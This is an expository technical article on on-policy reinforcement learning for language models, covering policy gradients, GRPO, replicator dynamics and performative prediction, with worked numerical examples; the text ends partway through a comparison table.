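# On-policy reinforcement learning and training data that depends on the learner

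## Fixed datasets, self-generated data and the idea of training as selection

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries things, receives a numerical score for each attempt, and learns to score higher. In supervised learning, the more familiar kind, someone supplies examples of correct behavior before training starts, and the program learns to reproduce them. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the program learns from attempts it has just made. Its training data therefore depends on what it can already do, and every change to the program changes the data that comes next.

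*Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (Andrew Barto and Thomas Dietterich, 2004) uses character recognition as an example of supervised learning. Each input is an image of eight by eight pixels, labeled with one of the 95 printable ASCII characters. The images come from a fixed probability distribution. The designer chooses a space of hypotheses, which are possible functions from images to characters, and the learning algorithm searches that space for the one with the smallest average error on the labeled examples. In a neural network, each hypothesis is a setting of the parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does with an input. The set of labeled images stays the same throughout training, even if the classifier still mistakes every 7 for a 1 halfway through.

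In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a model that learned mathematics from its own attempts. Its developers started with a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual stage of training it to imitate worked solutions. At each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. A program checked the final answer against the known correct one, or ran the model's code against test cases, and added a reward for following a prescribed format. Each update then favored the answers that had scored better than others to the same question. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

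The questions and their correct results were fixed in advance, like the labeled images, and the run went through them about 1.6 times. But during the run, the model itself generated the text it learned from. Its answers grew longer on average throughout, and it checked earlier steps and tried alternatives more often, so the data late in training looked quite unlike the data at the start.

Barto and Dietterich distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised learning by noting that the learner chooses its data points instead of receiving them from a fixed distribution. They compare it to walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal. The caller can check how good the signal is at the present spot, but can't tell from that reading where the best spot is or which way to walk next. By contrast, a label gives a classifier the right answer even if the classifier would never have guessed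 it. In reinforcement learning, if all 16 answers to a question are wrong, the rewards contain no information about what a right answer looks like.

Many current language models go through both kinds of training. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes fitting the model to supervised examples and then applying reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The developers preferred such checks to a second model trained to predict the reward, because noise in that model's scores could obscure the useful signal. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) uses a very simple version of this set-up. The model answers 128 prompts at a time, five times each, and receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, built its model Composer 2.5 on an open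 base model and says that 85% of the compute goes into additional training and reinforcement learning.

### Policies, rollouts and the source of the data

A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. When a neural network with parameters $\theta$ implements the rule, the usual symbol is $\pi_\theta$. The notion comes from robotics and games, where the situation might be a position on a board and the action a move, but it carries over to language. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, spell out the translation. The situation is the prompt $x$ together with the text written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a complete answer $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

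$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\;\cdots\;\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer, in order. Each token becomes part of the context in which the model chooses all the later ones, so a small difference early in a long argument can completely change the rest.

One sampled run of a policy, such as a complete answer or a played game, is a rollout. The reward is the number that the rollout earns. In a game, points may arrive along the way, and Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add them up over the whole run, with a discount on later ones. For a mathematics answer with a single verdict at the end, there is nothing to add up. The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected reward,

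$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big]$$

which is the average one would get by drawing prompts, letting the model with parameters $\theta$ answer them, and scoring the answers with the reward function $r$. With a fixed checker, the parameters affect this average only through the answers that the model tends to write.

That definition doesn't specify where the data for an update comes from, and methods differ on this point. On-policy training uses rollouts from the current version of the model, while off-policy training uses rollouts from another source. In the classic off-policy arrangement that Levine and colleagues describe, every version of the policy adds its experience to a common store, and each update draws on the whole store. Offline training goes further and uses only a fixed dataset, which may have been collected with a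 policy that nobody can now identify.

Zhao and colleagues warn against confusing "off-policy" with "offline". Data is off-policy if something other than the current model produced it, and training is offline if no new data arrives while the model learns. If a model learns from a steady stream of solutions by a stronger model, its training is not offline, but all of its data is off-policy.

The line between on-policy and off-policy training is also unclear in practice. To save time, DeepSeek's developers had the model write 8,192 answers at once, split them at random into 16 batches, and made one update per batch. Only the first update used answers from exactly the current model. The data's staleness, meaning the number of updates made since the model generated it, rose from 0 at the first update to 15 at the last. Under a strict definition, fifteen of the sixteen updates were off-policy,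 but people commonly call runs like this one on-policy because the answers come from a very recent version of the same model.

### Selection and control

People who reason about what training will produce often picture it as selection, in which training scores many possible models or strategies and the good ones survive. John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems*, which proposes a research program on the nature of agents, argues this way. If one strategy strictly dominates another, then, all else equal, we should expect training or evolution to select the dominant one. This picture is appealing because someone who knows the candidates and the scoring rule can say a good deal about the winner without following the search step by step. That shortcut is doubtful when the learner generates its own data, because its earlier steps help determine what data it meets later.

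A distinction by Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, makes the doubt more precise. In *Selection vs Control* (2019) Demski argues that the word "optimization" covers two clusters of things that people ought to keep apart. The model case of selection is a search algorithm such as simulated annealing, which constructs a possible solution, gets feedback on how good it is, tries again many times over, and finally returns one result. Such a process has four marks:

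- It can try any element of the search space directly.
- It gets feedback on the quality of each element that it tries.
- The quality of an element does not depend on what the process chose earlier.
- Only the final output matters.

A heat-seeking missile is the model example of control. It flies only one path, getting partial feedback from its sensors along the way, and each adjustment affects both the outcome and the options that remain. The missile can still be described as hitting a small target in a large space of possibilities, but the other possibilities are flights that never happened, so any claim about them needs a theory of what would have happened.

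Reinforcement learning falls on both sides of this division. Demski gives it as an example of a process in which earlier choices can completely change how good later ones would be, which is a mark of control. Yet he places stochastic gradient descent "solidly" among selection processes, even though its feedback is imperfect. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, makes many small parameter changes, each based on a random sample of data. Reinforcement learning on language models uses variants of it. Demski also says that people now often use reinforcement learning "to produce effective agents, rather than as an effective agent". They run it until it yields a good policy and do not mind how badly the early versions performed. He calls this use offline because only the end product counts. Offline in this sense does not mean training on a fixed dataset, so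 DeepSeek's on-policy run would qualify.

These remarks are compatible because they concern choices at different levels. A robot that turns into the wrong corridor changes the value of its next moves, just as a model that opens a proof with a false step changes the value of its next line. This is control, and it happens within a single rollout. The remark about gradient descent concerns the training algorithm, which searches over the network's weights from outside the rollout. On-policy training links the two levels because the feedback that guides the search comes from rollouts generated with the current weights. Demski's essay does not discuss this combination.

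Two of Demski's asides bear on this. The first concerns searches that, like gradient descent, look only at small modifications of the option they have just considered. Demski does not think this turns them into control, because every option is still available in principle and the algorithm merely restricts itself to a shorter list at each step. On this account, following one path in small steps does not by itself disqualify training as selection. The second aside is that one could disrupt a search by giving it an objective that depends on the choices it makes while searching. Demski sets this aside as a curiosity of decision theory, but it is close to what people mean when they say that a model trained on its own outputs has no fixed target. Whether on-policy training really is such a case matters a great deal for the view of training as selection.

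The marks work better as test questions than as a definition, and Demski uses them that way. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly picks among slot machines with unknown payouts. Earlier pulls do not affect later odds, but he still classes the problem as control because every pull wins or loses real money. He also classes natural selection as selection, even though it never produces a final output. By the end, he suspects that "selection" and "control" may describe two kinds of analysis more than two kinds of object, and says he is somewhat confused about the whole matter.

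### Three things that could be the candidates

Asking whether on-policy training selects from a fixed space requires saying what it would select, and writers on the subject mean at least three different things.

The candidates for selection may be outputs. Barto and Dietterich mean these when they report that reinforcement learning is called "selectional", in contrast to "instructional" supervised learning. The learner has to try alternative actions and use the evaluations to move toward the better ones. In DeepSeek's run, the alternatives were the 16 answers to a question. The space of possible answers was every text up to a maximum length, which the developers raised once, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200. The checker would have graded the same text the same way at any point in the run. The model's training history determined which of these texts it wrote, and therefore which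 ones the checker graded.

Selection could also act on component behaviors, which are habits, strategies or motivations inside a model. Several can be present at once and compete for influence. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris expect AI systems to end up with "cognitive patterns", including motivations, that lead to behavior which causes those same patterns to be selected. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, traces the possible consequences of the actions a pattern chooses, one of which is that the pattern has influence when the model is deployed. At this level, the outcome plausibly depends on the path training takes. For example, rewards cannot act on a habit of rechecking calculations until the habit appears in a rollout, and it raises reward only if the model can recognize a mistake, an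 ability that earlier training may or may not have produced.

The candidates may also be whole parameter settings, each of them a complete model. Once the developers have chosen the network's architecture, the space of candidates consists of every combination of values that its parameters can take. This is the modern form of the hypothesis space in character recognition. Demski uses the same example, writing that the element a search constructs can be "a specific combination of weights for a neural network". The natural score for a setting is its expected reward. A commenter on the online essay *Optimisation* doubts that the word "candidate" applies to gradient descent, because it keeps no pool of alternatives and rejects none.

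The question is for which of these candidates, if any, self-generated data makes the space or the scores depend on the path training took. The space would depend on the path if earlier updates could add or remove candidates. The scores would depend on it if the same candidate could earn a different score depending on how training reached it. Both claims are stronger than the claim that the path affects which candidates training tries or where it stops. Any search that moves in small steps can end in different places from different starting points, even when the space and scores stay fixed.

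## How a model's own samples determine each update

Outputs are the easiest of these candidates to examine, because the formula for a single update shows how each output's reward changes its probability. The formula starts from expected reward. For one fixed prompt, this is a sum over every output $y$ that the model could write, each weighted by its probability:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)$$

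Training needs the gradient of $J$, which is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. With a fixed checker, only the probabilities depend on the parameters:

$$\nabla J=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y)$$

Nobody can compute this sum for a language model, because there are far too many possible texts. An average over the model's own outputs would be much easier, since a few samples are enough to estimate it. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\pi_\theta(y)$ turns the sum into such an average:

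$$\nabla J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\,\big]$$

The last step uses the calculus rule that the derivative of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's derivative divided by the quantity.

Statisticians call $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ the score function, a name unrelated to the reward. It points in the direction that makes the output $y$ more probable. It equals $\nabla\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, and the division corrects for likely outputs appearing more often in the sample. To estimate the gradient, one samples an output from the model, obtains its reward, and multiplies the score function by that reward. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, point out that the reward need not be differentiable or even continuous, so a program that runs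 test cases can supply it. But the estimate is noisy, because a single reward doesn't show how a slightly different output would have done.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, built a family of learning rules on this identity and named it REINFORCE. After each output, the parameters change by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

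where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $b$ is a baseline, a number to subtract from the reward. Williams proved that, with one learning rate for all parameters, the average of this change is exactly $\alpha\nabla J$. Individual updates can point in quite different directions.

The rule extends to outputs with many steps. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the update multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor $r-b$. If a correct proof contains unnecessary steps, the update makes them more likely along with the rest. Williams found that the multi-step version learned especially slowly, and attributed this to its spreading credit and blame evenly over everything before the reward.

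### An example with three actions

A language model chooses each token through a softmax. The network computes a number for every option, called its logit, and the softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Suppose that the policy is just a table with one adjustable logit per action. If the learner samples action $a$, the score function is $1-\pi(a)$ for that action's own logit. If it samples some other action, the score function for the logit of $a$ is $-\pi(a)$, because raising one probability lowers the rest. Averaging over what the learner might sample, with a learning rate of 1 and no baseline, gives

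$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_a]=\pi(a)\,r(a)\,\big(1-\pi(a)\big)-\sum_{b\neq a}\pi(b)\,r(b)\,\pi(a)=\pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-J\big)$$

An action's logit rises if its reward is above the current average, and the size of the change is proportional to how often the policy already takes the action.

In a simple example, a policy chooses among actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Their rewards are 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, so the policy mostly chooses the worst action and almost never chooses the best. Its expected reward is $0.70\times0.5+0.29\times0.6+0.01\times1.0=0.534$.

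| Action | Probability | Reward | Reward minus J | Expected logit change | Logit change if a label says "C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.5 | −0.034 | −0.0238 | −0.70 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.6 | +0.066 | +0.0191 | −0.29 |
| C | 0.01 | 1.0 | +0.466 | +0.0047 | +0.99 |

C exceeds the average by seven times as much as B does, yet B's logit rises four times as fast. The last column shows supervised learning on the same policy, with C as the fixed label. The usual supervised loss, cross-entropy, is the negative log-probability of the label. A gradient step on it raises C's logit by $1-0.01=0.99$, more than 200 times the expected change under reinforcement learning. The supervised update to the correct action's logit is largest when the policy rarely chooses that action, which is also when the expected reinforcement learning update is small.

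The factor $\pi(a)$ comes from the softmax, whose slope is shallow where a probability is close to zero. Changing the logit of C barely changes how often the policy chooses C, so it barely changes expected reward, and the gradient is small. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) derives the same update for a learner that sees the rewards of all actions at every step and samples nothing, so the small gradient isn't caused by the learner trying C only once in a hundred attempts.

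### Baselines and advantages

All three rewards in the example are positive, so without a baseline, REINFORCE raises the logit of whichever action it samples. Sampling A raises its logit by $0.5\times0.30=0.15$. The expected change in A's logit is negative only because samples of B and C lower it.

Subtracting a baseline removes much of this noise without changing the average. Probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and

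$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\,\big]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

This works for any baseline that does not depend on the sampled output. A common choice is the expected reward. An action's advantage is its reward minus this average, shown in the fourth column of the table. With this baseline, sampling A lowers A's logit by about 0.01.

A sample of C now raises its logit by $0.466\times0.99$, or about 0.46, which is almost half the increase from a supervised label. But this update happens only when the policy samples C. Williams reported that an adaptive baseline can greatly speed up learning and sometimes changes its outcome. The theorem about the average update holds for every permitted baseline, but it describes only expected changes and does not rule out lasting effects from unlucky samples.

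### Groups of answers

A learner usually doesn't know its expected reward and has to estimate it. One solution is to train a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model, avoids the critic. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a critic is typically as large as the policy, so leaving it out saves a good deal of computation. Instead, the policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its standing within the group:

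$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. The full objective also limits how much a single round of updates can profit from changing an answer's probability. It usually adds a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from a reference policy, which is normally the starting model.

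DeepSeek's reasoning run used groups of 16. With that group size and a reward of 1 or 0, a single correct answer among 15 wrong ones has an advantage of about +3.87, and each wrong answer has about −0.26. If eight answers are right and eight wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1. The same correct answer can therefore be reinforced strongly or weakly, depending on what else the model wrote for that question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that people often run GRPO with many samples per prompt because the advantage is based entirely on comparison with the other answers.

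If all the answers score the same, whether they are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of each advantage and the standard deviation that divides it are both zero. Standard implementations then set the advantages to zero, and *ExTra* (2026) proves that under this convention the reward contributes no gradient. Only the KL penalty, if there is one, still changes the model.

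Between these extremes the size of the lesson varies smoothly. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO step on a prompt equals

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\times\big(\text{mean score function of right answers}-\text{mean score function of wrong answers}\big)$$

where $k$ is the number of right answers. The first factor is the standard deviation of the rewards. For a group of 16 it is 0.5 when the group splits evenly, 0.24 when one answer is right or one is wrong, and 0 when all agree. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, a group is silent in this way with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. At a success rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer and teach nothing.

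A prompt also has no effect on the update when all of the model's sampled answers to it are correct. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, reports that the number of such prompts kept growing during training, so fewer and fewer prompts in each batch had any effect. The system therefore draws extra prompts and discards those with all answers right or all wrong, which means the model's current ability also determines which questions it learns from. In a labeled dataset, by contrast, an example that the model always gets wrong is often the one with the largest gradient.

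### The replicator equation

The expression "current share times reward above average" has a long history in evolutionary biology. The replicator equation describes natural selection in a population of several types:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i\,(f_i-\bar f)$$

Here $p_i$ is type $i$'s share of the population, $f_i$ is its fitness, and $\bar f$ is the average fitness. Types with above-average fitness spread, and a common type gains more members in the same time than a rare type with equal fitness.

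A policy can be read as such a population. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, note that picking a random member of a population in which everyone plays one fixed action is the same as sampling an action from a policy. If fitness is reward, $\bar f$ is $J$, and the right-hand side becomes $\pi(a)(r(a)-J)$, the formula for the expected logit change. But the replicator equation applies it to the probabilities themselves, whereas the policy gradient applies it to the logits. The change in the logits then has to pass through the softmax to reach the probabilities, which brings in the current probabilities a second time. In continuous time, Hennes and colleagues write the result as

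$$\frac{d\pi(a)}{dt}=\pi(a)\Big(\pi(a)A(a)-\sum_b\pi(b)^2A(b)\Big)$$

where $A(a)=r(a)-J$ is the advantage.

The natural policy gradient removes the extra factor. It measures the length of a step by how much the probability distribution changes, using a quantity called the Fisher information, whereas the ordinary gradient measures how far the parameters move. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) show in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that, for a softmax over fixed options, each logit then rises at a rate equal to its option's reward, up to a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities, and the probabilities follow the replicator equation exactly. In discrete steps of size $\eta$, the natural gradient multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta Q(a)}$ and rescales them to sum to 1 (*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward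 MDPs*, 2025). Here $Q(a)$ is the expected total reward after choosing $a$, which in the three-action example is just $r(a)$.

Under the natural gradient, which follows the replicator equation, the probability of C initially grows at a rate of 47% per unit of time, against 7% for B. Under the ordinary gradient, C grows at 1.6% and B at 3.0%, so the ratio of C's probability to B's falls. If both rules run continuously with the same learning rate, the natural gradient makes C the most probable action after about 8.5 units of time, and B never leads. The ordinary gradient first moves the policy to B, which overtakes A after about 19 units and rises above 90%. C takes the lead only after about 230 units.

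The distortion can even make a bad action more likely for a while. If C's reward were 0.4, the lowest of the three, its probability would still rise at first under the ordinary gradient. C's logit would fall slowly, and the larger fall in A's logit would more than offset this.

Hennes and colleagues show that the distortion slows adaptation when circumstances change. Their learner plays matching pennies, where it wins by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent. It also has a third action that always forfeits the round. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails afterwards. By then, the ordinary gradient has made tails improbable, which slows the learner's recovery. The gap between the learner's total reward and that of the best fixed action grows in proportion to the length of the game, whereas it stays constant with Hedge, a method equivalent to the replicator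 equation in discrete steps. Their algorithm, Neural Replicator Dynamics, changes one line of the ordinary method so that the update bypasses the softmax. It adapted faster than the ordinary gradient in several small card games.

If the options stay fixed and expected updates run long enough, the ordinary gradient and the replicator equation drive the probabilities of the same options toward zero. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, under the ordinary gradient, these are all the options with less than the maximum reward. Their result for options that tie for the best reward differs from the replicator equation, which preserves the ratio between those options' probabilities. The ordinary gradient keeps widening the lead of whichever option was more probable at the start.

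These results concern policies with a separate logit for each option, but a language model doesn't have a separate logit for each whole answer. Its answers share parameters, so an update that favors one proof also changes the probability of many unsampled texts. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) simplify the problem by grouping the possible answers to a prompt into a few recurring lines of reasoning and assuming that each has its own logit. Under that assumption, GRPO follows a replicator-like equation, which they describe as "pure selection". Finite groups add random fluctuations, which they compare to genetic drift, the chance variation in the makeup of small populations.

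To test the equation, they trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Python tasks with a deliberately unreliable checker. Accuracy rose when the checker accepted correct programs more often than incorrect ones and fell when it did the opposite, as the equation predicts. This is fairly weak support, since almost any account of learning from reward would predict the same reversal. It also doesn't show that individual lines of reasoning become more common at the rates the equation gives.

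For outputs, though, "selection" can be defined exactly. The candidates are the possible outputs, their probabilities are their shares of the population, and their rewards are their fitness. With a separate logit for each output, the natural policy gradient carries out this selection exactly, and the ordinary gradient distorts it. Each output's reward stays fixed as the policy changes, but the average it is compared with changes. In the example, B gains at first because its reward of 0.6 is above the average $J$ of 0.534, but the same reward counts against it once $J$ passes 0.6.

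## Expected reward as a fixed function of the parameters

That moving average is the expected reward $J(\theta)$, which changes during training only because the parameters do. In the three-action example, we can calculate before training that $J$ is 0.534 at the original probabilities and 0.70 when the policy picks each action a third of the time. A learner that reaches the second policy after a thousand updates has an expected reward of 0.70 at that point, the same as a learner that starts with it.

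If the distribution of prompts, the reward function and the rules of any environment stay fixed, every parameter setting has a definite expected reward $J$ before training starts, even though nobody can calculate it exactly for a language model. So if the candidates are whole parameter settings, neither the space of candidates nor their scores depend on the path training takes. This satisfies Demski's third mark of selection, that the quality of an element does not depend on earlier choices.

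The blog post *Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL* describes a case in which the fixed target is hard to doubt. The task is to find the lowest point of the parabola $L(w)=\tfrac12(w-5)^2$. Instead of adjusting $w$ directly, the learner draws values of $w$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, receives the reward $-L(w)$ for each, and adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by policy gradient. It generates all of its own data, and the data moves as $\mu$ does. Yet its expected reward is

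$$J(\mu,\sigma)=-\tfrac12\big((\mu-5)^2+\sigma^2\big)$$

which is as fixed as the parabola. If self-generated data were enough to deprive training of a fixed target, then finding the bottom of a parabola this way would have no fixed target either.

### How the gradient accounts for the changing data

One could accept that $J$ is fixed and still doubt that training follows it, because each update uses data from the current model and the updated model will produce different data. Calculus answers this doubt. Suppose that a loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ and the distribution $p_\theta$ of the data $z$ both depend on the parameters. Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, split the gradient of the average loss into two terms, which one can write as

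$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta}[\ell(z;\theta)]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(z)\big]$$

The gradient of the expected loss has one term for how the loss changes on the present data and a second for how the data changes with $\theta$. Supervised learning on a fixed dataset has only the first term. In on-policy reinforcement learning with a fixed checker, the loss $-r(y)$ does not contain $\theta$, so the first term is zero and the policy gradient consists entirely of the second.

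Cyffers and colleagues study classifiers that people react to, for example by altering their loan applications. They object that estimating the second term in this form requires a formula for $p_\theta$, which is unrealistic when the data comes from people. This difficulty does not arise with a language model, because the model computes the probability of every token it writes. If the model also acts in an environment, the environment's probabilities do not depend on $\theta$ and drop out of the gradient.

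### Optimal policies and stable policies

Cyffers and colleagues' work belongs to the theory of performative prediction, which deals with predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) represents such effects with a distribution map $D(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of data that results from using the model with parameters $\theta$. The data changes with the model, but the map is fixed, so the same model always produces the same distribution. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the environment reacting to each model as if it were the first one used. Perdomo and colleagues count reinforcement learning as a case of performative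 prediction, where $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of situations and actions that the policy produces.

Their main tool is the decoupled performative risk,

$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta')\big]$$

which is the average loss of the model $\theta'$ on data that the model $\theta$ produced. It gives two different meanings to the idea of a best model:

- A model is performatively optimal if it minimizes $\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta)$, the loss of each model on its own data.
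- A model $\theta$ is performatively stable if, on the data it produces, no other $\theta'$ has a lower loss. Retraining it on its own data returns the same model.

In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecaster predicts a coin flip from a feature $X$ that is either $+1$ or $-1$. The forecast probability of heads is $\tfrac12+\theta X$, but the true probability is $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$, so the forecast affects the outcome. Under squared error, the stable model has $\theta=\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal model has $\theta=\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$ and $X=1$, the stable model forecasts heads with probability 75%, which matches the true probability. The optimal model forecasts 83%, but the true probability is only 77%. Its average error is still slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188), because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable.

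Retraining may also never settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever, although the loss of each forecast on its own data is a fixed function with its minimum at ½. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that choosing at random among the successive models restores stability under any distribution map, as long as the learning algorithm's average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. However, a stable mixture is not necessarily optimal.

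### Refitting in the three-action example

With the loss $-r(a)$, $\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')$ equals $-J(\theta)$ for every $\theta'$. The performatively optimal policy is therefore the one with the highest expected reward, which always picks C. But this loss is useless for retraining on a batch of samples, because changing $\theta'$ does not change the rewards of actions already taken.

A common alternative is to fit the policy to its own samples by supervised learning, giving more weight to samples with more reward. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), several methods for language models follow this pattern, including STaR and ReST. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, analyze an exact version with positive rewards. In the one-step case, each round finds the policy $\pi_{\theta'}$ that maximizes $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,r(a)\log\pi_{\theta'}(a)$,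 and the solution is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a)=\frac{\pi(a)\,r(a)}{J}$$

In the example, one round changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 to about 0.655, 0.326 and 0.019. B becomes the most probable action after five rounds, and C after seven. The probability of C passes 90% after twelve rounds.

If the policy instead starts by always picking A, then $J=0.5$ and the new probability of A is $1\times0.5/0.5=1$. Every sample is an A, so refitting leaves the policy unchanged, with an expected reward of half the maximum. Always picking B is stable too, with an expected reward of 0.6. Štrupl and colleagues note that the update leaves any deterministic policy unchanged. They also prove that refitting converges to the global optimum if the policy can represent every distribution exactly, but in this example C must start with nonzero probability.

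Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions. One is that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The logarithmic loss used in refitting is not strongly convex.

$J$ is a fixed function of the parameters even when some stable policies score poorly. Always picking A scores 0.5 and always picking C scores 1.0, whatever happened earlier in training. Stability is a property of the retraining procedure, which can stop at a low-scoring policy because its samples contain no information about the alternatives. Checking for stability requires only one model and its data, but Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that checking for optimality requires comparing every model on the data it would produce.

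In the example, the refitted policy can take any probabilities, but a neural network may not be able to represent every distribution. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (2020) describes the policy gradient as two alternating operations. One reweights the current distribution by reward, and the other finds a nearby distribution that the network can represent. If the network can't approximate the reweighted distribution well, expected reward may not rise, even though the reweighted distribution is better.

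Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) introduced the problem of an environment that changes in response to the policy in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*. Expected reward can still be a fixed function of the parameters in this setting, provided the environment's response depends only on the current policy and not on earlier ones. The difference between stable and optimal policies still matters, and Chen and Huang (2025) describe a provable gap between them in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*.

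### Fixed objectives behind common variants

GRPO seems harder to fit into this account, because the advantage of a correct answer depends on how the rest of its group scored. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that for right-or-wrong rewards its average update still follows the gradient of a fixed function. Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the probability that the model answers question $x$ correctly. They show that several popular methods climb a function of the form

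$$J_h(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(p_\theta(x))\big]$$

where $h$ is some increasing function. REINFORCE has $h(p)=p$, which gives ordinary expected reward.

In a very large group, the standard deviation of the rewards is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the advantages by it multiplies the ordinary gradient $\nabla p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This factor is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, so by the chain rule

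$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

GRPO thus does gradient ascent on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over the questions. For finite groups, Davis and Recht derive an exact but more complicated function for each group size. Their result assumes that every update uses fresh answers from the current model, and it leaves out the limits and penalties that full implementations add.

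*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a family of objectives, called MaxRL, that runs from expected reward to the logarithm of $p$. The logarithm is the usual objective of supervised learning when a question has one correct label. The construction uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct, which equals $1-(1-p)^k$. The objective of order $T$ is

$$J_T=\sum_{k=1}^{T}\frac{1}{k}\,\text{pass@}k$$

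With $T=1$, $J_T$ is $p$, and as $T$ grows its gradient approaches that of $\log p$. To maximize it, the learner samples $N$ answers and averages the score functions of only the correct ones. The expected update is exactly the gradient of $J_N$. If one of 16 answers is correct, its score function has a weight of 1, compared with 1/16 in REINFORCE without a baseline. Extra answers only reduce noise in REINFORCE, but here they change which function the learner maximizes. The function stays fixed as long as $N$ does. *RL2ML* (2026) constructs another family of objectives with the same exact match between the number of answers and the function.

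These objectives differ in the weight by which they multiply $\nabla p$ for a question:

| Chance of success, p | Expected reward | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 16 | MaxRL, T = 16 | Logarithm |
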